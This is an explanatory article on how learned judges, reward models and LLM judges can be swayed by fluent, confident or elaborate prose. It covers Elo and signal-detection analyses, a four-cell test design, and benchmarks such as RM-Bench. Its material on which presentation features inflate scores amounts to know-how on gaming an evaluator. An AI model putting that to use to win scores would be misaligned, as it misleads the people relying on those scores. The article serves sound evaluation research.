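# Do learned judges mistake fluency for correctness?

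## Learned judges, fluency and correctness

A learned judge is a trained system that scores or ranks work such as essays, chatbot answers, computer programs or scientific papers. Testing organisations use learned judges to mark exams, and AI developers use them to compare models. Developers also train models on the scores, so the models learn to produce whatever scores well. These uses mostly rely on the score reflecting the quality of the content. But the score may also partly reflect the quality of the writing, and a judge may miss a mistake because the prose around it is smooth.

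For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answer 40 everyday questions in several deliberately flawed ways. One answer to a question about dealing with stress recommends, in faultless English, ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", an invented blend of flute-playing and yoga. Another gives sound advice about exercise, sleep and food, but in a struggling learner's English: "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation".

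A judge choosing which answer a stressed person should follow ought to rank the clumsily written one first, though it could reasonably lower that answer's score somewhat for being harder to read. The opposite order would be defensible for a judge marking an English exam.

Wu and Aji had people and models compare the answers two at a time, and turned the results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which a higher number means more wins. Over all 40 questions, GPT-4's judgments gave smooth answers with several major factual errors a rating of 861, and correct answers with a learner's grammar 771. Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also favored the smooth wrong answers, 979 to 904. Human experts favored the correct ones, 1108 to 892. By the Elo formula, GPT-4's gap means that the smooth wrong answer should win about 63% of the time, while the experts' gap means that it should win about 22%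 of the time. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their figures are rough. Both models are more than three years old, so the results illustrate the problem but are little guide to how often a current judge makes this mistake.

### Three kinds of judge

The oldest kind of learned judge still in wide use is the feature-based essay scorer, such as e-rater, a well-known one from ETS, the testing organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams. E-rater measures a set of features in each essay. Those listed in ETS's *How the e-rater Engine Works* include the proportion of grammar errors, the complexity of the vocabulary, organisation and development, and a measure of content that is itself based on vocabulary. A statistical model combines these into one overall score, using weights chosen to match the scores human readers gave to a set of training essays. None of the listed features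 measures whether a claim is true, and ETS's *About the e-rater Scoring Engine* says that the engine "doesn't have the ability to read".

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a text into a number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the standard form: a prompt and a response go in, and a single score comes out. Developers fit it to pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, then train another model to raise the score. Only differences between scores mean anything. If two responses have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

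1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

A one-point lead therefore predicts a 73% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Such a score predicts what people would like. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, it is not necessarily a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. Reward models usually learn to predict preference, though some learn from labels that mark a whole solution, or each step of it, as right or wrong.

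An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate something. The prompt contains the task, one or more answers, the criteria and sometimes a reference solution, and the model outputs a score or a verdict, often with an explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did a lot to gain acceptance for LLM judges, but it only measures agreement. If style swayed the people, a judge could match them by being swayed too.

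### Scoring one item or comparing two

A pointwise judge scores one item at a time. A pairwise judge compares two and picks the better, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that a pairwise judge can pick up small differences that separate scores would miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. Pairwise judging is common in collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while grading against a rubric needs pointwise scores. Ordinary reward models learn from pairs and then score items one at a time.

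Style can affect the result more or less depending on whether a judge compares two answers directly or scores each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one a judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. With four open models as judges, the rewrite flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and about 9% of preferences derived from separate scores.

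Some of that gap may arise because scores are coarse. In a second set of answers, which all met the instructions equally well, separate scoring gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. A judge that rarely declares a tie must usually pick a winner even when the answers are equally good, and style may be the only difference left. The flips are also not errors in themselves, because the chatbot answers had no independent measure of quality, but they do show that a change meant to be irrelevant can alter a pairwise verdict.

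### Correctness, fluency and framing

Content is correct if it is true, valid or working by a standard independent of the judge. That standard might be a reliable record for a factual answer, a line-by-line check for a proof, or a run of the tests for a program. It can't be the judge's own score or the score of another judge with the same biases.

Fluency covers grammar, smoothness, coherence, format and a confident tone, which are surface qualities that can change while correctness stays fixed. Machine translation evaluators have long made a similar distinction, scoring fluency separately from adequacy, which is how much of the original's content the translation keeps.

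Fluency and correctness are sometimes hard to separate. Wu and Aji treat coherence as part of language and logical consistency as part of accuracy, but a paragraph whose steps don't follow from one another can fail on both. Changing "may reduce symptoms" to "reduces symptoms" makes a sentence sound more confident, but it also makes a stronger claim, which may be false. To change fluency alone, a rewrite must leave the claims unchanged.

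Framing is how a text presents the meaning and importance of its content. An author can, in equally good English, describe the same two-point gain on a benchmark as a modest improvement or as evidence for a new paradigm. Framing matters most for scientific papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that rhetorical rewriting changes a paper's review scores without changing the reported content.

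### When good writing is fair evidence

A judge that can't check the content has some reason to give weight to fluency. Among people writing unaided, care in the prose and care in the work tend to go together. The standard explanation in economics is that a signal is informative when it is easier to produce for people who have the quality it signals. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern among programmers applying for jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, applications tailored to the job predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Employers valued a clearly better-tailored application (one standard deviation) about as much as a $26 lower bid, with bids ranging from $30 to $250. After the models arrived, tailoring stopped predicting successful completion. The study measures tailoring, not polish, but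 the mechanism should apply to any writing that used to take skilled effort.

Suppose that 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones are well written. A reader of a well-written paper should then double the odds that it is sound. If software raises both figures to 95%, good writing should no longer change the reader's odds.

Language models now help write most papers in at least some fields. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked words that language models overuse and estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of such help by December 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates 87% for astronomy in the first half of 2026. Most of this help is probably editing, since almost all the astronomers who declared their use gave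 grammar, clarity or language as the purpose. But editing is enough to make polished prose unreliable as a sign of careful work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues without offering data that reviewers used polish as proof of work, which did little harm when writing well took more effort, and that they should now mostly disregard it.

The available data are less clear-cut than the argument. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of machine help, but a worse chance among papers with such signs. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference.

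"Complexity" here is an inverted readability formula that counts long sentences and long words. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), written by editors at the journal *Organization Science*, uses the same formula but interprets the same change as worse writing. Neither study measures fluency in the sense of clean, smooth prose. The editors invited authors to revise 11.9% of submissions with little or no machine writing, and 3.2% of those where it dominated. When they compared papers by the same author, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that it has a lot to do with which authors rely on machine writing.

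In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 2.5 million full papers and found shifts in the use of about a thousand words, while most longer-term trends in vocabulary, structure and topics continued. This is consistent with widespread light editing. But averages over a whole field don't show which papers were polished, so they can't settle whether polish still separates good papers from bad ones.

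Fluency is therefore weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be, though nobody has measured well by how much. Judging care by fluency was always unfair to people writing in a second language, whose grammar reflects their schooling more than their care. Fluency is weakest as evidence when a model wrote the text outright, because such text is fluent by default regardless of the depth of the underlying work, as *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) observes of AI research agents. Even at its best, fluency was only a substitute for checking, so once a judge has found an error, smooth prose is no reason to consider it less serious.

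### Missing errors, rewarding presentation, masking and reversal

"The judge was fooled by good writing" can describe several different faults. We can tell them apart by comparing the judge's scores for four versions of the same work: correct and fluent, correct and plain, wrong and fluent, and wrong and plain. The correctness effect is the change in score when only correctness changes, and the fluency effect is the change when only fluency changes. The scores below are invented.

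| Judge | Correct, fluent | Correct, plain | Wrong, fluent | Wrong, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows content only | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Misses the error | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewards presentation | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Masking | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Reversal | 9 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

A learned judge may miss errors for reasons unrelated to style. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced this to 3, so much of the problem was that GPT-4 had difficulty checking the answers.

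The judge that rewards presentation adds two points for fluency but deducts four points for the error in either style. Masking means deducting less for an error in fluent work than in plain work, here two points in fluent work and five in plain work. Of these faults, masking is the closest to what people usually mean by being fooled. Reversal means ranking a wrong but fluent piece above a correct but plain one. It can occur without masking, as in the last row, where the judge deducts two points for the error in both styles but adds four for fluency. In general, reversal happens when fluency adds more to the score of wrong work than correctness adds to the score of plain work.

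Wu and Aji's ratings look like the last row. GPT-4 rated smooth, correct answers at 1482. It penalized major factual errors by 621 points, but bad grammar by 711. The experts deducted 270 points for major factual errors and 54 for bad grammar. When Wu and Aji had GPT-4 rate accuracy alone, it rated the ungrammatical correct answers well above those with major factual errors, 1018 to 794. It is impossible to say whether there was masking as well, because no answer in the set was both wrong and ungrammatical.

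A fluency effect is not always a fault, because judges are sometimes meant to grade writing quality. ETS describes the tasks that suit e-rater as ones scored for writing quality "rather than correctness of claims made in the response". An essay scorer should give credit for good grammar on such a task, and an objection would have to be about using it for something else. Wu and Aji, by contrast, asked in their prompt about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and grammar is relevant to those criteria only to the extent that errors make the response harder to read.

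Many prompts fall in between. Under one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and return only a whole number from 0 to 100. Some reward for clear writing is therefore legitimate, but the prompt gives no weights, so the right amount is unclear. A score of 70 could equally belong to an accurate answer that is hard to follow or a clear answer that is wrong.

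## How to test whether a judge takes fluency for correctness

A single score doesn't show how much of it came from the writing, so a tester has to change the writing and the correctness separately and see how the score changes each time. The experiment is simple but easy to get wrong, and at least one large, apparently solid effect turned out to come from broken test items.

### Setting up the test

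The tester first establishes which items are correct without using the judge. The easiest way is to construct items whose correctness is known in advance. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), language models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. In each wrong version, the restaurant broke exactly one requirement, such as the budget, and a customer review in the prompt revealed this. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assembled answers from a bank of true and false statements and defined an answer's quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones.

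The next step is to write matched versions of each item, which differ in fluency but make the same claims. It is tempting to skip this, collect ordinary answers in varying styles and correct for style statistically afterwards. Xu and colleagues show why that can't work with pairwise judgments alone. Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is θ + *cx*, where θ is the answer's quality, *x* is 1 if it is fluent and 0 if it is plain, and *c* is the weight of fluency in the judge's score. The chance that answer A beats answer B then depends only on

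(θ_A + *cx*_A) − (θ_B + *cx*_B).

If we add one point to the quality of every fluent answer and subtract one point from *c*, every prediction stays the same. So no number of judgments can show whether a judge overrates fluent answers or correctly rates them higher because they are better.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real judgments, using authoritative-sounding but empty clauses as the presentation feature. Even their largest sets of comparisons, 26 times the size of their smallest, carried no information about *c*. The same judgments gave a usable estimate of *c* once the analysis treated two versions of the same content as equal in quality.

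A pairwise judge should see every pair in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers formatted in markdown with the same content in plain prose. The formatted answer initially always came first, so a preference for formatting would have looked the same as a preference for the first answer, and Soumik added pairs in the opposite order. A judge that scores items one at a time should get the versions in random order, each in a fresh conversation so that it can't compare them.

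The prompt and settings should stay fixed throughout the test, because both can change the errors a judge makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that prompt design rarely changed how often judges were right. But detailed prompts reduced accepted wrong answers, as a share of all the judges' mistakes, by 28.9 percentage points. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that temperature, the setting that controls randomness, affected both how well three models told true from false and how readily they answered one way or the other.

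Models may also give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so the tester should repeat each judgment. One of Chen and colleagues' five judges gave inconsistent verdicts across three runs in 17% of cases, and two others did in 1%. Repeating judgments makes each item's result more reliable but doesn't add items. Chen and colleagues planned 4,560 judgments on 19 tasks, so they based their margins of error on the tasks. A tester should likewise calculate the difference within each item, then average across items.

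### The four-cell design

Crossing correctness with fluency gives four versions of each item. Suppose that a judge's average scores out of 10 are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Fluent | Plain | Gain from fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of the error | 1 | 2 | |

The correctness effect is the average number of points lost to the error, (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The fluency effect is the average number of points gained from fluency, (1.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2. So fluency affects this judge's scores more than correctness does. There is masking, because the error lowers the score by 2 points in plain work but only 1 in fluent work. There is also a reversal, because the wrong but fluent version scores 7 and the correct but plain version scores 6.5.

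Counting reversals item by item is also useful, because an average lead of half a point could mean that most items are slightly out of order or that a few are badly out of order.

Masking is harder to establish than the other effects because it is a difference between two differences, with no averaging to reduce the noise. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, a 100-item test would measure the fluency effect to within about 0.2 points, but masking only to within about 0.4. Measuring masking to within 0.2 points would take 400 items.

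A cap on scores can also make masking appear where there is none. Suppose a judge starts at 5 points, adds 4 for correctness and 3 for fluency, and can give at most 10. Work that is both correct and fluent then gets 10 instead of 12. An error lowers the score by 4 points in plain work but only 2 in fluent work, even though the judge gives correctness the same weight in both. Masking that appears only near the maximum score is therefore weak evidence. A reversal is more robust because it depends only on which score is higher.

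### What half of the design can show

Many tests use only two of the four versions. A planted-error test compares correct work with the same work containing a known mistake, usually both in fluent prose. The invented judge would score the version with the mistake 1 point lower. That penalty is small, but it could be small because the judge is bad at spotting errors in any style.

In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase reference answers to 100 questions, then add factual errors in four steps while keeping the prose smooth. In one series, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4 to August 5, 1776, then to 1781, and the final version has the colonies breaking from Spain instead of Britain. The judges' scores mostly fell as the errors accumulated, which is evidence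 that the judges detected errors. But because every version was fluent, the test can't show whether fluency made the errors harder to detect.

A judge that objects to everything will catch every planted error. To correct for this, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) plants out-of-date clauses in answers and subtracts the judge's false-alarm rate on matched correct answers from its catch rate. It also counts a catch only if the judge names the right clause and gives the right reason.

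A presentation-only test compares fluent and plain versions of the same work, usually correct work. In this example, it would show that fluency adds 1.5 points to correct work, but not that it adds 2.5 points to wrong work. Running both half-tests still leaves out the version that is wrong and plain. The tester would have scores of 8 for correct, fluent work, 7 for wrong, fluent work and 6.5 for correct, plain work. Those scores are enough to show the reversal, but not whether fluency masks the error. There would be no masking if the missing score were 5.5, whereas a score of 4.5 would mean that fluency halves the penalty. Wu and Aji's data also lack the wrong, plain version.

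Asking the judge for separate correctness and style scores takes even less work, but it doesn't replace the experiment. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges rate chatbots on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. They conclude that the judges couldn't distinguish the criteria. That may be right, but the scores may also correlate because better chatbots are better at most things. Only varying the criteria separately would show which explanation is correct.

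### Yes/no verdicts

Some judges only accept or reject. For these, signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Let *H* be the share of correct items that the judge accepts, and *F* the share of wrong items that it accepts. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations: *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. The two measures are

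*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2.

The measures *d*′ and *c* come from a model in which the judge gives each item a hidden score and accepts every item that scores above a threshold. Correct items score higher on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, *d*′, measures how well the judge tells correct items from wrong ones. When *d*′ is 0, the judge accepts both equally often. The position of the threshold is *c*. When *c* is 0, the threshold is halfway between the two averages, and a negative *c* means that the judge accepts too readily.

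The first row below shows how a hypothetical judge handles plain work. The other two rows show different ways fluent prose might affect the judge. The accuracy figures are for equal numbers of correct and wrong items.

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain work | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Fluent work, lower threshold | 91% | 37% | 1.67 | −0.50 | 77% |
| Fluent work, less ability | 63% | 37% | 0.66 | 0 | 63% |

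Either way, the judge now accepts 37% of wrong items, so a test needs correct items to tell the two cases apart. A judge with a lower threshold accepts more correct items than before, and a judge with less ability accepts fewer. In the four-cell design, the fall in *c* from plain to fluent work is the fluency effect, and any fall in *d*′ is masking.

The distinction matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a shifted threshold calls for recalibration, while lost ability calls for a more capable judge. But if fluent prose lowers the threshold, recalibrating with a stricter cutoff for all work would correct the verdicts on fluent work and also reject more good, plainly written work.

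Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied these measures to 14 models judging answers to questions about images. With the answer held fixed, adding a plausible explanation reduced the average rejection rate from 42% to 30% for wrong answers and from 23% to 13% for correct ones. The threshold fell by about 0.4, with no clear change in *d*′. Accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. An explanation adds claims as well as smooth text, so the test doesn't isolate fluency. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of text doesn't explain the effect.

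The threshold can also move the other way. Chen and colleagues attached increasingly detailed accounts of the checks supposedly behind each recommendation. The judges went on catching nearly every error, but the share of correct recommendations that they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. (Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so in their paper a negative *c* means a strict judge.)

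The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. The usual fix adds half an item to the number accepted and one to the total. If a judge accepts none of 20 wrong items, *F* becomes 0.5/21 and *z*(*F*) is −1.98. If it accepts none of 200, *z*(*F*) is −2.81. A near-perfect judge can therefore appear to improve only because the test got longer. The formulas also assume that hidden scores are equally spread out for correct and wrong items. Cacioli used a fuller model that drops this assumption but requires graded confidence ratings as well as yes/no verdicts.

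### How a test can mislead

A rewrite meant to change only the style can easily change the content. *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (2026), a different paper from Wu and Aji's, gives the rewriting model a list of what must stay the same, then checks the results. One of its edits changes how confident the writing sounds, and it is hard to do that without making the claims stronger or weaker. Cruder edits can also change the content, such as the random character changes that *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) uses to test an automated scoring system.

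In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, scores barely changed until the edits reached about 35% of characters, and fell sharply from 40%. By then the text was close to random strings, so it had lost its content as well as its fluency.

Models also make changes that nobody requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o reword film reviews to change whether they began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect their quality. A reward model gave one review full of typos −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6, because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the original feature. Both rewrites were free of typos and scored −5.6, so the false effect disappeared. This works only if the unrequested changes are the same in both directions. A model that makes a text more fluent might also correct a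 planted error, and wouldn't put it back when making the text plainer.

The tester should also confirm that the edit changed fluency. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a fluency-rating prompt that tells the model not to penalize false claims. A similar prompt could provide a quick check, but people should also rate a sample, since the rating model, like the judge, may confuse fluency with correctness.

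Wrong answers written by a model need careful checking. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, found that one judge's selection accuracy was about 64% in Turkish and 96% in English because of errors in how the wrong answers were generated. A software setting had cut them off after about two words, mostly in the middle of an opening such as "Of course". Another 12% were copies of the right answer, so the judge had nothing to choose between. With the setting fixed, accuracy rose to 100%. Ballı discovered the errors by reading the wrong answers. Before that, the gap had persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500, and a follow-up experiment had seemed to explain it.

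Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating anything. If 30% of items are broken, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one broken item, but if only 10% are broken, the same chance requires reading 44. Scripted errors, such as a changed number, are easier to check because a program can compare the text before and after.

A planted error is a fair test only if a careful reader could find it with the materials provided. If someone changes a sample size from 412 to 421 throughout a paper, no reviewer can tell without the data. Correct work can be just as hard to confirm. In half of Chen and colleagues' trials, the reviews didn't identify the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the reasons the judges gave for rejecting correct recommendations were complaints about this. Labelling the reviews eliminated those complaints and reduced false rejections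 by every judge. It makes sense to try the items on competent people first and to drop any they can't settle, before anyone looks at the judge's scores.

Judges may be right to give some credit for presentation. Soumik had two people compare 30 pairs of answers with the same content, and they chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This gap between judges and people is better evidence of a fault in the judges than the judges' figures alone, though 30 pairs is a small sample. Length can also correlate with quality. In one collection of machine-written summaries, people gave the longer ones higher scores, and when Xu and colleagues corrected for length, the share of the best summaries they recovered fell from 52% to 43%.

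Scores vary from run to run, so reporting only the items whose score rose will show an effect even when the edit has none. If each score randomly moves up or down by a point, the items that rose will show a gain of one point. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after an edit, which has a milder form of this problem. Suppose that 8 of 80 correct verdicts become wrong, while 8 of 20 wrong verdicts become correct. The measure is 10%, but the judge is as accurate as before. Judging the unedited items a second time would show how much of the 10% is noise.

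If a second language model supplies the answer key, the test measures agreement between two models that may both favor fluent prose. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took part of their key from their 60 judges, each a combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort. They counted a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the judges gave it. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 items, which guaranteed every judge a score of at least 71.5%. Shared mistakes were probably rare because the judges were given verified reference answers, but in a fluency test such a key could hide the errors the test is meant to find.

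High accuracy on pairs matched for style is also weak evidence that a judge doesn't mistake fluency for correctness. The invented judge ranks correct above wrong when both answers are fluent (8 to 7) and when both are plain (6.5 to 4.5), so it would score 100% on such pairs. It fails only when a fluent wrong answer (7) is paired with a plain correct one (6.5). A real judge's accuracy can also depend on how the pairs were chosen. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. It agreed with the verdicts on 94% of the ordinary pairs, but on only 58% of one group designed to make the worse answer look attractive.

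## Judging answers to questions

### Wu and Aji's flawed answers

The stress advice described earlier comes from a set of answers that Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write, twelve for each of 40 questions. There were six kinds of answer, each written once at about 100 words and once at about 50. One kind was correct. Three kinds were in good English but had factual errors: one minor error, several minor errors (mostly invented names and wrong numbers) or several major ones. The last two kinds were meant to be correct but to read as if an English learner had written them, with either spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that didn't have the intended flaws.

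The raters were 377 American crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries (the "experts"), the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Claude 1.3. The table shows their Elo ratings for the longer answers and the short correct ones.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
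| Several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, bad spelling | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

GPT-4 was good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones when both were fluent. Under the Elo formula, its ratings imply that a correct answer has a 97% chance of beating one with major errors, compared with 83% for the experts' ratings and 59% for the crowd workers'. The human judges declared more ties, which brings ratings closer together, so the comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage. Still, GPT-4's reversal came from a very heavy penalty for bad grammar, not from a failure to detect errors.

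Length had a similar effect. GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, while the experts rated them about equal. The prompt asked about level of detail, so some preference for longer answers was legitimate. But Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found cases where it gave too little weight to errors it had noticed, preferring an answer with several major errors to a short correct one.

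The reversal disappeared when GPT-4 rated accuracy alone. Wu and Aji asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate prompts. On accuracy, bad grammar lowered ratings by only 182 points, while major errors lowered them by 406. The criteria still affected each other. On language alone, GPT-4 rated answers with major errors 420 points below correct ones, although both were in good English. Separate questions didn't help the crowd workers, who rated short correct answers 963 on accuracy and short answers with major errors 955.

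Feuer and colleagues' judges gave nearly interchangeable scores on different criteria, but each judge gave all its scores in a single response. Asking about one criterion at a time changed the raw scores a lot but left the ranking of chatbots the same. When the researchers tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its scores on the criteria, 26% of the variation remained unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. So a judge's accuracy score can be a poor guide to why it preferred an answer overall.

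### Benchmarks for correctness and style

JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers to a difficult question is objectively correct. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the best reward models scored only about 64%, where guessing would score 50%.

The best judges now do far better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of models on JudgeBench. GPT-4.1 scored 72%, GPT-5.2 scored 89%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 93%. Cheaper judges can still score about as low as the leading judges of 2024. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) got 61.5% with the open model Qwen3-32B.

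Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, so they usually don't differ much in style. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a judge would still pick the correct answer when the wrong one is better presented.

RM-Bench, also from 2024, was built to test that. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has one correct and one wrong answer in each of three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting. Each correct answer is compared with each wrong one, giving nine pairs. In "normal" pairs the styles match, in "easy" pairs the correct answer is more elaborate, and in "hard" pairs the wrong answer is. A mistake on a hard pair is therefore a reversal, in which the judge prefers the more elaborate wrong answer, and the drop in accuracy from normal to hard pairs shows how much the style contributed.

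In Li and colleagues' sample of 500 prompts, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 91.8% of normal pairs, where the styles matched, and 90.1% of hard ones. Its error rate was only 1.7 percentage points higher on the hard pairs, so most of its failures were probably missed errors that had little to do with style.

Style mattered more for JEV, a commercial judge that outputs a probability for each possible verdict without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 85.4% on normal pairs to 76.6% on hard ones. A Skywork reward model got only 70.6% of the hard pairs right, though it was better than both JEV and GPT-6 at choosing the best of four answers on another benchmark.

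Other reward models may do better. Nandakishore measured an average accuracy of 92.3% across all the style pairings for a Skywork model of about the same size. To reach that average, the model must have got at least about 77% of the hard pairs right, even if it was perfect on the easy and normal ones. The difference presumably comes from the model version or the sample.

RM-Bench tests more than fluency, because a detailed answer usually has more content than a concise one. A judge might reasonably give some credit for the extra content, though not enough to prefer a wrong answer.

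### Questions a judge can and can't settle

The ideal test would first have each judge answer the questions, and would then compare its grading on the questions it got right with its grading on those it got wrong. Li and colleagues come close to this by distinguishing between verdicts that a judge can read directly from the text and verdicts that it must work out.

Judges do well when the prompt contains the evidence. In one task, they had to decide whether a supplied passage supported an answer. GPT-6 scored 88% and JEV 87%, but many of the benchmark's labels were wrong. After people corrected the labels on 240 of these answers, GPT-6 scored 98% and JEV 96% on them. Both also correctly judged 99% to 100% of pairs in which one program had a visible bug.

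The two judges differed much more when they had to work out the verdict. On logic puzzles, GPT-6 was right 96% of the time and JEV 68%. On RM-Bench's maths questions, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 16 points overall and 23 points when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. This fits the idea that a judge relies more on presentation when it can't work out the answer, but that isn't the whole explanation. On RM-Bench's chat questions, JEV beat GPT-6 by 10 points when the better answer was more elaborate and trailed by 9 when the worse answer was. So part of JEV's apparent skill at judging chat must have come from favoring elaborate answers.

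Misleading style also made JEV's confidence less reliable. When it gave an RM-Bench verdict at least 90% probability, it was wrong on 1.5% of easy pairs and 7.9% of hard ones.

The judges did worst when they had to check general chatbot responses for false claims without any source. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on 56% of 200 responses, where guessing would get 50%, and JEV and GPT-4.1 mini did slightly worse. Their average stated confidence still ranged from 91% to 96%. GPT-6 wasn't in this test, and some of the labels may be wrong here too. The results show that these judges couldn't check the claims, but not whether fluent prose fooled them, because the test had no plainly written versions of the responses for comparison.

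### Confident, hedged and emotional wording

An honest answer sometimes includes a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how such phrases affect a judge's verdict. It added either hedges or expressions of confidence to chatbot answers to factual questions, then asked judges to mark each answer correct or incorrect against a reference answer.

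As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their neutral wording and 91.2% with confident phrases, but only 73.7% with hedges. Hedging also reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted, from 17.9% to 11.4%. In signal-detection terms, hedging made the judge stricter (*c* rose from about −0.27 to 0.29) and worse at telling right from wrong (*d*′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.8). With answers from another chatbot, New Bing, hedges lowered the acceptance rate for correct answers by only about 7 percentage points. Cai and colleagues found a different effect for plausible explanations, which made judges more lenient without clearly affecting *d*′.

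GPT-4o also compared pairs of answers, and adding a confident phrase to the correct answer didn't help it choose correctly. It chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both were neutral, 90.9% when only the correct answer had a confident phrase, and 88.3% when only the correct answer had a hedge. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 77% to 47% when the correct answer was hedged. Human raters judged single answers, and their accuracy hardly changed with either kind of phrase. It was 87.3% for neutral and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, though the test covered only 100 answers.

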